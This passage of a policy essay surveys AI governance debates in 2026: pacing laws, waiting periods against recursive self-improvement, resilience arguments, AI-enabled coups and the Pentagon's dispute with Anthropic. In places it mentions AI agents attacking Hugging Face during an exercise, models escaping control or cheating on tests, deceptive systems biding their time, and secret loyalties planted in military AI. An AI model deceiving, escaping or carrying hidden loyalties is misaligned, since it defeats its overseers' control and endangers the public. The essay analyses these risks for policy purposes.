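Governments can also tighten rules as evidence of danger grows. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might fairly soon look "less like airplanes and automobiles and more like weaponizable nuclear materials". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes this line against him. A government could certify and inspect AI as it does aircraft, then restrict it like plutonium if tests show it has become that dangerous. Legislators wouldn't have to define superintelligence first, but they would need tests that reveal the danger in time and officials willing to act on the results.

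### The November plan

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The company would have to assess the model's risks when training begins, and again when its own staff start using the model. Anthropic had long argued for assessing models at commercial release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own exercise, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

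Government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, would then test the model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If they found an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block the model's release, its use inside the company, or further training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

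Outside evaluators would work inside the company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. In September Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell how the company trained it or what its staff have been using it for.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. When he first made the comparison, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar at the University of Wyoming, found it misleading because bank supervisors can order a bank to drop a line of business or replace its managers, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report (CNBC, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026). The November plan largely addresses her criticism, at least on paper, because the evaluators would give evidence to a government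 that could stop the model.

If the finished model were much more capable than existing ones, the laboratory would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Capability thresholds would also block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

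The plan includes strong export controls on chips, to stop China from catching up in the meantime. But as Parekh notes, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. The extra year or two he hopes to gain would use up that lead, unless the controls widen it or China slows down too. In his September essay, Amodei proposed coordinating with China but admitted that this may be hard to achieve and verify.

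### Why the wait applies to AI research

The waiting period is meant to address recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but it already does a growing share of the company's development work. Each better model speeds up research on the next, but people may still need just as long to examine each one. If examining a model takes two months and building its successor takes one, the successor will exist before people have finished examining the model that helped design it. An unnoticed fault, such as cheating on tests, could then affect several later models.

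A waiting period gives the examiners a head start. It would also cost a company less than a ban on release, because customers could use the model in the meantime. Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A waiting period would delay superintelligence only modestly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

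Suppose a laboratory must wait W days before using a new model that would raise its research speed from s to r. During the wait, it does work that would have taken W × s/r days with the new model, so it loses W × (1 − s/r) days. A 60-day wait sets the laboratory back 12 days if the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, and 30 days if it doubles the speed. The wait therefore slows a laboratory most when its models are improving fastest, as a control measure should, but the direct loss on each model is always less than the wait itself.

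So the wait wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Its main value is giving people time to inspect a model before it starts doing research. The capability thresholds might cause a much longer delay, depending on where the law sets them.

A company might also avoid the wait by upgrading its model in many small steps, none of which makes it "significantly" more capable. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a California bill from December 2026 deals with this by counting the wait from the model's most recent change.

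### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter later reached 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for such tools to be prepared, not for an immediate slowdown. People who disagreed about whether to slow down could therefore sign the same letter.

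Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race each other, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. A law can change this by penalising any laboratory that races.

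By September several company leaders were asking more openly for a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Amodei's first pacing essay followed on 12 September. Parekh writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed it within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Their support didn't oblige any of them to slow down.

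The companies can't simply make a deal among themselves, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, commented on a US government inquiry into such agreements in 2026. It argued that the central issue is whether a collaboration hurts consumers through, for example, "output restriction, price coordination, exclusion, or the suppression of innovation". Joint safety testing could meet that standard fairly easily. An agreement to hold back better models is harder to defend, because its purpose is more or less to restrict output. The companies could argue that consumers don't benefit from AI that nobody can control, but they would be taking a legal risk.

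In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation, such as sharing information about dangers. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

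Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies might use the exemption to protect their prices or keep out a new competitor. A law that makes every frontier company wait seems safer, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, about six weeks before the November plan, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It was much weaker than the plan. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a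 cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department couldn't block the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

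The burden of proof matters a lot when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose evaluators think a model has a one in ten chance of escaping and causing a disaster within a year. Most people would want to stop it, but a government lawyer might struggle to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, and the model might escape before the proof was strong enough.

Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved. Earlier in 2026 it had suspended its two most advanced models for several weeks to comply with US export controls (Fortune, 2026), and a government that can block any model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. But a law could guard against that abuse by letting the government block a model at once and giving the company a prompt hearing afterwards, so that the public doesn't bear the risk while the court decides.

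The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, treats state laws in much the same way. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

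Safety advocates had two main objections to the draft. First, it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and be paid by the laboratories they examined, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Second, the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards later, either for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Relying on Congress seems at odds with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

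Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino also said the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. That explains why the draft had no waiting period, but not why it had self-certified evaluators, because the FRONTIER Act had included licensing since July.

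The November plan reverses several of these choices. It includes licensed testers and an administrative power to block models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. However, the plan is an essay and, unlike the draft, is not written as legislation.

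### Rules that suit the companies

David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

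Kahn's reply shows that regulation needn't ruin an industry, but an industry can thrive even when its regulator has been captured, and its largest firms especially can. Hill observes that constant supervision is expensive, which can favour big companies that can afford it. Amodei's plan reduces this problem by exempting companies well behind the frontier. A smaller company would still become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor, though by then it would probably be spending enough on training to afford an audit.

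The October draft is better evidence of capture than the November plan, but it doesn't fit very well with Sacks's complaint that Amodei wants too much regulation. If Anthropic shaped that draft to suit itself, it did so by giving the government weak powers over the company, and the remedy would be tougher rules.

### Racing while asking for a speed limit

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the leading AI company should set the pace of development for the whole industry. He wrote as Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. Karpf's objection therefore supports having public officials write and enforce the rules more strongly than it supports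 rejecting the rules Amodei proposes.

Critics can also point to Anthropic's own waiting period of 14 days, far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop.

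Amodei can reply that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which he calls "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waited much longer alone, a less careful company might take the lead. A company can consistently support rules that would slow everyone down while keeping pace with its competitors. But Anthropic is near the front of the field, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so it matters more which laws the company supports. Democrats, whose leaders want to regulate AI, take control of Congress in January 2027. Anthropic will then have to decide whether to lobby for licensed testers and a government power to block models, or for something closer to its October draft.

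## The case for resilience or light regulation instead of special controls

A ban on superintelligence and a licensing system for its developers would both control AI at the laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put more effort into preparations outside the laboratory, so that hospitals, power grids and governments can cope with whatever AI companies release. David Sacks and Leading the Future, a political network with technology-industry money, also oppose special controls, but mainly because they want American companies to build quickly under few rules. The two camps would disagree about what an AI law should say, including whether America needs one set of AI rules or many regulators.

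### Why institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory may invent a better method suddenly, but others have to turn it into products, and organisations have to rearrange their work to use them. Electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

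AI can advance faster in tasks where mistakes do little harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because practising on real roads puts people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most high-stakes work to be more like driving than chess. Much of the knowledge within an organisation is also unwritten, so a model can't learn it by reading.

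Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test on patients. Even if AI made discovery instant, the drug would still take seven years unless someone changed the trials. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the analysis should start with bottlenecks like this. They would ask whether regulators could safely speed up testing, for example with computer simulations. They fault many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, for assuming that a powerful enough model would remove such obstacles. They also fault people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and who resist self-driving cars even where the cars are safer than human drivers.

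The argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker needn't wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. A gang can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may take a year to approve the software that would stop the gang. For misuse, they rely instead on the argument that society can strengthen its defences.

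### Spreading the defences

Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, the lasting response was to pay people who reported flaws, improve browsers and operating systems, and install fixes faster, while leaving people free to use computers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Both measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

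A resilient grid operator might keep dispatchers who can balance the grid by hand, and practise cutting off a failing region before the fault spreads. Those precautions would work whether the fault came from a hacker, a misaligned model or an animal damaging equipment.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run). They think nonproliferation is brittle. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, training is getting cheaper, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments would therefore need ever more intrusive powers to keep the restrictions working. A single breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat the restrictions and leave society unprepared. Restrictions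 would also concentrate the market, so that thousands of products might depend on one model and share its flaws.

They also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, nobody can soundly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model of how one would happen. They would therefore distrust any calculation that weighs the risk avoided by waiting against the benefits lost. That is a fair criticism of precise estimates, but a government that refuses to guess still has to decide what companies may build, and if it leaves them alone, it is acting as if the risk is small.

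The May essay gives three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary" and so needs a stronger justification: it acts before anyone has demonstrated the harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal government through emergency powers or executive orders. The Sanders–Casar bill shows the first two signs, but Congress would have to pass it in the usual way. The British draft would also need a vote in parliament, but it would then let a minister halt a company that had broken no rule.

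Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and power over it more widely, through competition, open-weight models and several regulators instead of one

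They say the policies in the first three groups will help no matter what AI becomes. But they admit that spreading AI more widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments could change course on competition policy, but they couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Under this approach, humans are in control when many institutions can each notice a failure, limit it and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, alarms, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and designs that make an AI system's actions reversible. They prefer these to having a person approve every action, which they think usually ends in rubber-stamping. They would generally leave control with users and the organisations that deploy AI, and move it to developers or governments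 only where necessary. They expect people's jobs to increasingly involve specifying and supervising the work of machines.

Someone still has to fund and organise all this, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at that kind of work. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Private money has started to arrive. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* But in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warned in *Load-Bearing* that America's critical infrastructure was adopting AI faster than anyone could safeguard it. If they are right, the institutions meant to absorb the shocks are becoming more exposed to them.

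### What changed after 2025

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping control of AI didn't require "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". They thought AI would automate AI research gradually and doubted that recursive self-improvement would arrive at a single moment. They also called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. By "speculative" they meant that the true risk might be zero and that research might settle whether it was.

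Their causal claim hasn't changed, but they now expect a rougher transition. By May 2026 they were saying that the transition wouldn't be smooth by default and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. In November Kapoor and colleagues predicted that capabilities would keep improving quickly and called for "dramatic institutional change". They also launched STABL, a research organisation whose topics will include progress towards recursive self-improvement.

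Their biggest concession is about automated AI research. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for the magazine Asterisk with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. The article lists preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement among the measures both sides support. Narayanan went further in a note in September 2026. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task anyone can specify, because people will do the work between the tasks, and he thinks this bottleneck is "essential for remaining in control". But he thinks that could change if AI research became a closed loop without people. He calls that loop a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds or definitions of superintelligence.

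It is uncertain how soon AI systems might be able to do AI research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credit for running experiments. The people who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They responded to criticism from automated reviewers mostly by adding caveats.

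Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The result also fits what Narayanan and another of the study's authors already believed. But a second run with a different model failed in much the same ways, and Epoch AI, a separate research group, found something similar. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the published technique's performance gain.

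METR estimates that AI has helped to double Anthropic's rate of progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR credited AI with 80 per cent of the acceleration, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Even so, the estimate is compatible with agents being unable to choose a good research question, because they can make researchers much faster by doing the engineering. Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgement, so his case for human control can't depend on those weaknesses.

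### Light rules and the race with China

Leading the Future raises money largely from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to influence American elections. According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, the group believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

Regulation is feared to favor incumbents because some compliance costs are the same for every developer. A required $5 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue from a company making $50 billion, but a quarter of the money of a start-up with $20 million. This worry has less force against rules that apply only at the frontier, as Amodei's would. Brockman's spending against regulation also counts somewhat against the argument, since an incumbent's president has little commercial reason to fight rules that would protect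 his company.

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, makes a more detailed case against controlling AI development in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution. He doubts that safety tests before release would work, because a model has so many possible uses and the technology moves so fast. He warns that even rules that only require companies to keep records can turn into "compliance theater". That danger is real, but it may be as much a reason to let an agency update its tests as to have none.

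Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in hiring or medicine, and already do. He sees three obstacles to controlling the development of more capable AI worldwide.

Koonin's first obstacle is verification. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count uranium, but from outside, a computer cluster training a model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone with the finished model can copy it in seconds. The second obstacle is self-interest. Countries have repeatedly missed or abandoned their climate targets when the costs became visible, and AI also brings military power. Democracies would comply visibly, while compliance would be "optional" for authoritarian states. Koonin therefore calls slowing Western companies without slowing the others equally "strategic abdication".

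Koonin's third obstacle matters most for whether a ban could last. The people who would lose from restraint include oncologists, farmers and teachers, and he doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. A ban might pass after a frightening accident, then lose support as people came to think it was delaying useful discoveries.

Koonin probably overstates how easily anyone can build advanced AI. He writes that a bedroom can be a laboratory and that a credit card and a cloud account are enough. Yet he also wants America to keep its lead at the frontier, and that lead would not be worth keeping if the best models were so easy to build. His point is stronger for models some way behind the frontier, which could still be dangerous.

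His own programme includes some regulation. American laboratories would have to document their models' capabilities, test results and incidents for a government body, which could require them to fix problems. He also wants narrow treaties, for example on AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems, and public money for research into how models work internally. He differs from Amodei mainly in rejecting approval before release. He also treats resilience as part of national strength. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) does the same, making resilience and risk management core parts of a strategy for competing in AI.

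### One rulebook or fifty

Koonin counts about 370 AI-related measures introduced in American state legislatures in the first half of 2026. His paper doesn't argue for overriding them, but Leading the Future does, and the Trump administration has asked Congress for a uniform national standard. Because a model works the same way in every state, a company that sells it in several will often follow the strictest state's law everywhere. That state's legislature can then set policy for people in other states, who didn't elect it. Start-ups also have fewer lawyers than large companies such as Google to work out where state laws conflict.

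These are good reasons for a national law, but they don't determine how strict it should be. A weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws would leave people less protected than before, and a mistake in it would apply everywhere at once. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, perhaps even competing ones. They point to self-driving cars, where state, local and federal authorities set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke licences. California's DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and Cruise fell behind. Sacks had this kind of agency in mind when he mocked Amodei's plan.

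Supporters of light regulation argue that people keep control of AI as customers, litigants and voters. They can stop buying a bad product, sue under existing law, or elect a government that will change the law. Koonin adds that control depends on which country leads in AI, because American voters and courts have no power over a laboratory in China. Customers, courts and voters do have real control over companies, but customers and courts mostly act after something has gone wrong. A rich company can compensate a patient for a botched diagnosis, but the damage from a pandemic would be more than any company could pay for.

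### Failures too large to recover from

Supporters of prohibition and pacing reply that resilience works only if a failure leaves enough people and institutions to repair the damage. A hospital can restore its records from a backup after a cyberattack, but nobody would be left to repair the damage after human extinction.

Smaller failures could also arrive too quickly. *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, because people find destructive uses for a new technology more easily than constructive ones, and institutions need time to catch up. Suppose hospitals need six months to secure their systems after each big improvement in AI hacking. If these improvements come once a year, hospitals are secure half the time, but if they come every three months, hospitals are never secure. Even people who rely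 mainly on resilience therefore have a reason to want slower progress, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the causal claim itself. It predicts recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and argues that the resulting models will be capable enough to make today's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. A superintelligence might not have to wait for factories to reorganise if it could design and run its own.

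Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give AI power in stages. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, it would be withdrawn and fixed long before anyone let it run a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had more power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can use AI to detect it and can examine a model's internals. They also argue that many defences against criminals would work against a misaligned model.

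The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the idea of giving AI power in stages, because OpenAI's agents were still being tested and nobody had trusted them with anything important. But a company can survive that kind of failure, so the attack doesn't show that resilience is hopeless.

A better answer to supporters of a ban is that bans can fail. If one country cheats, or training becomes too cheap to restrict, people everywhere will need secure hospitals and power grids, so anyone who wants a ban should want resilience too. But this doesn't show that resilience could replace prevention if a single failure might be permanent.

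The two sides disagree less about automated AI research than one would expect from their slogans. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" would target recursive self-improvement, Amodei's waiting period would slow it, and Narayanan considers its closed-loop form, in which no human researchers take part, a good subject for regulation. Enforcing a rule against the closed-loop form would require inspectors inside the laboratories, because the people who run hospitals and power grids could not tell whether human researchers were still involved.

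## Whose control, and whether human control is good in itself

An inspector at an AI laboratory could confirm that people still directed its AI, but not that they were the right people or wanted the right things. Campaigners for human control usually mean control by humanity as a whole, but each model is controlled by particular people, who become more powerful the better it follows their instructions. Some philosophers also doubt that controlling AI is always good, especially if AI systems come to have interests of their own.

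### Obedient machines and the people who command them

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on other people. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, and a president who wants to jail opponents needs police officers and clerks. If enough of those people refuse, the plan fails, but AI that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

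Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI that beats the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as planning, weapons development and hacking. They describe three ways such AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so that an army's software works normally for years and then obeys that person. A few people could also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to gain power until they are ready to act. The most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and Davidson and colleagues think they could succeed even in an established democracy.

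In all three cases the AI does what someone wants. A laboratory that worked out how to make models obedient would make the first kind of coup easier. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose remedies that mostly divide control instead of tightening it. They want AI projects to audit models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. However, sharing a model with more people also makes it easier for criminals to misuse.

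The argument is a forecast that depends on AI replacing most of the people whose help a plotter needs. Armies still consist mainly of people, so a plotter today would have to win many of them over. This danger is also linked to the danger of AI taking power for itself. One reader of the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. An attempted coup could therefore end with the AI in power.

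A newer political movement has a similar worry about power. Gage calls its members "AI populists" and summarises their belief as "the problem is who controls AI, not the technology". Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund them, and all ten candidates they targeted in the November 2026 general election lost. They are right that a safe model is still dangerous if the wrong people control it, but changing the owner may only change who can abuse it. If a government nationalised the leading laboratory, the head of state would gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Ownership also matters little if nobody can control a superintelligence.

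### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought over who should set the limits on Anthropic's model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

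In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that these concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or the Pentagon would either declare the company a risk to its supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable.

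Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

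Each side could claim to be defending human control. Anthropic didn't want a machine deciding whom to kill, or a government able to watch all its citizens at once. The Pentagon wanted elected leaders to command the armed forces without having to ask an unelected company for permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supported the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

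The Pentagon had some reason for this worry. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had once suggested the military call them in real time to ask for exceptions to the two limits. An officer facing incoming missiles wouldn't have time for that call. But the Pentagon had an easier remedy. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

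Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and that no evidence suggested Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Anthropic can't alter Claude or shut it down once it is running on a military system, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also undermined its own case on 4 March, the day after the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

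On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Lin had applied a 2010 law about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, but the appeals court applied a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. The majority reasoned that although Anthropic had no remote kill switch, it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the military couldn't keep using an old version forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down in the middle of an operation. The majority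 rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

Katsas was right that training gives a developer influence over a model, but that is true of every developer, including those that accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers. If that influence were enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could buy no AI that it hadn't trained itself. Anthropic stood out because it said openly what it wouldn't allow. A developer planning to build a secret loyalty into its model would have no reason to argue about the contract. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

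On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

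Even if Anthropic wins, a company's ethical objections are a weak check on a government, which can turn to another company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A company can also change its mind, or use a veto to serve its own interests. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" standard, however, is only as strict as the law, and if Amodei is right, surveillance law is out of date.

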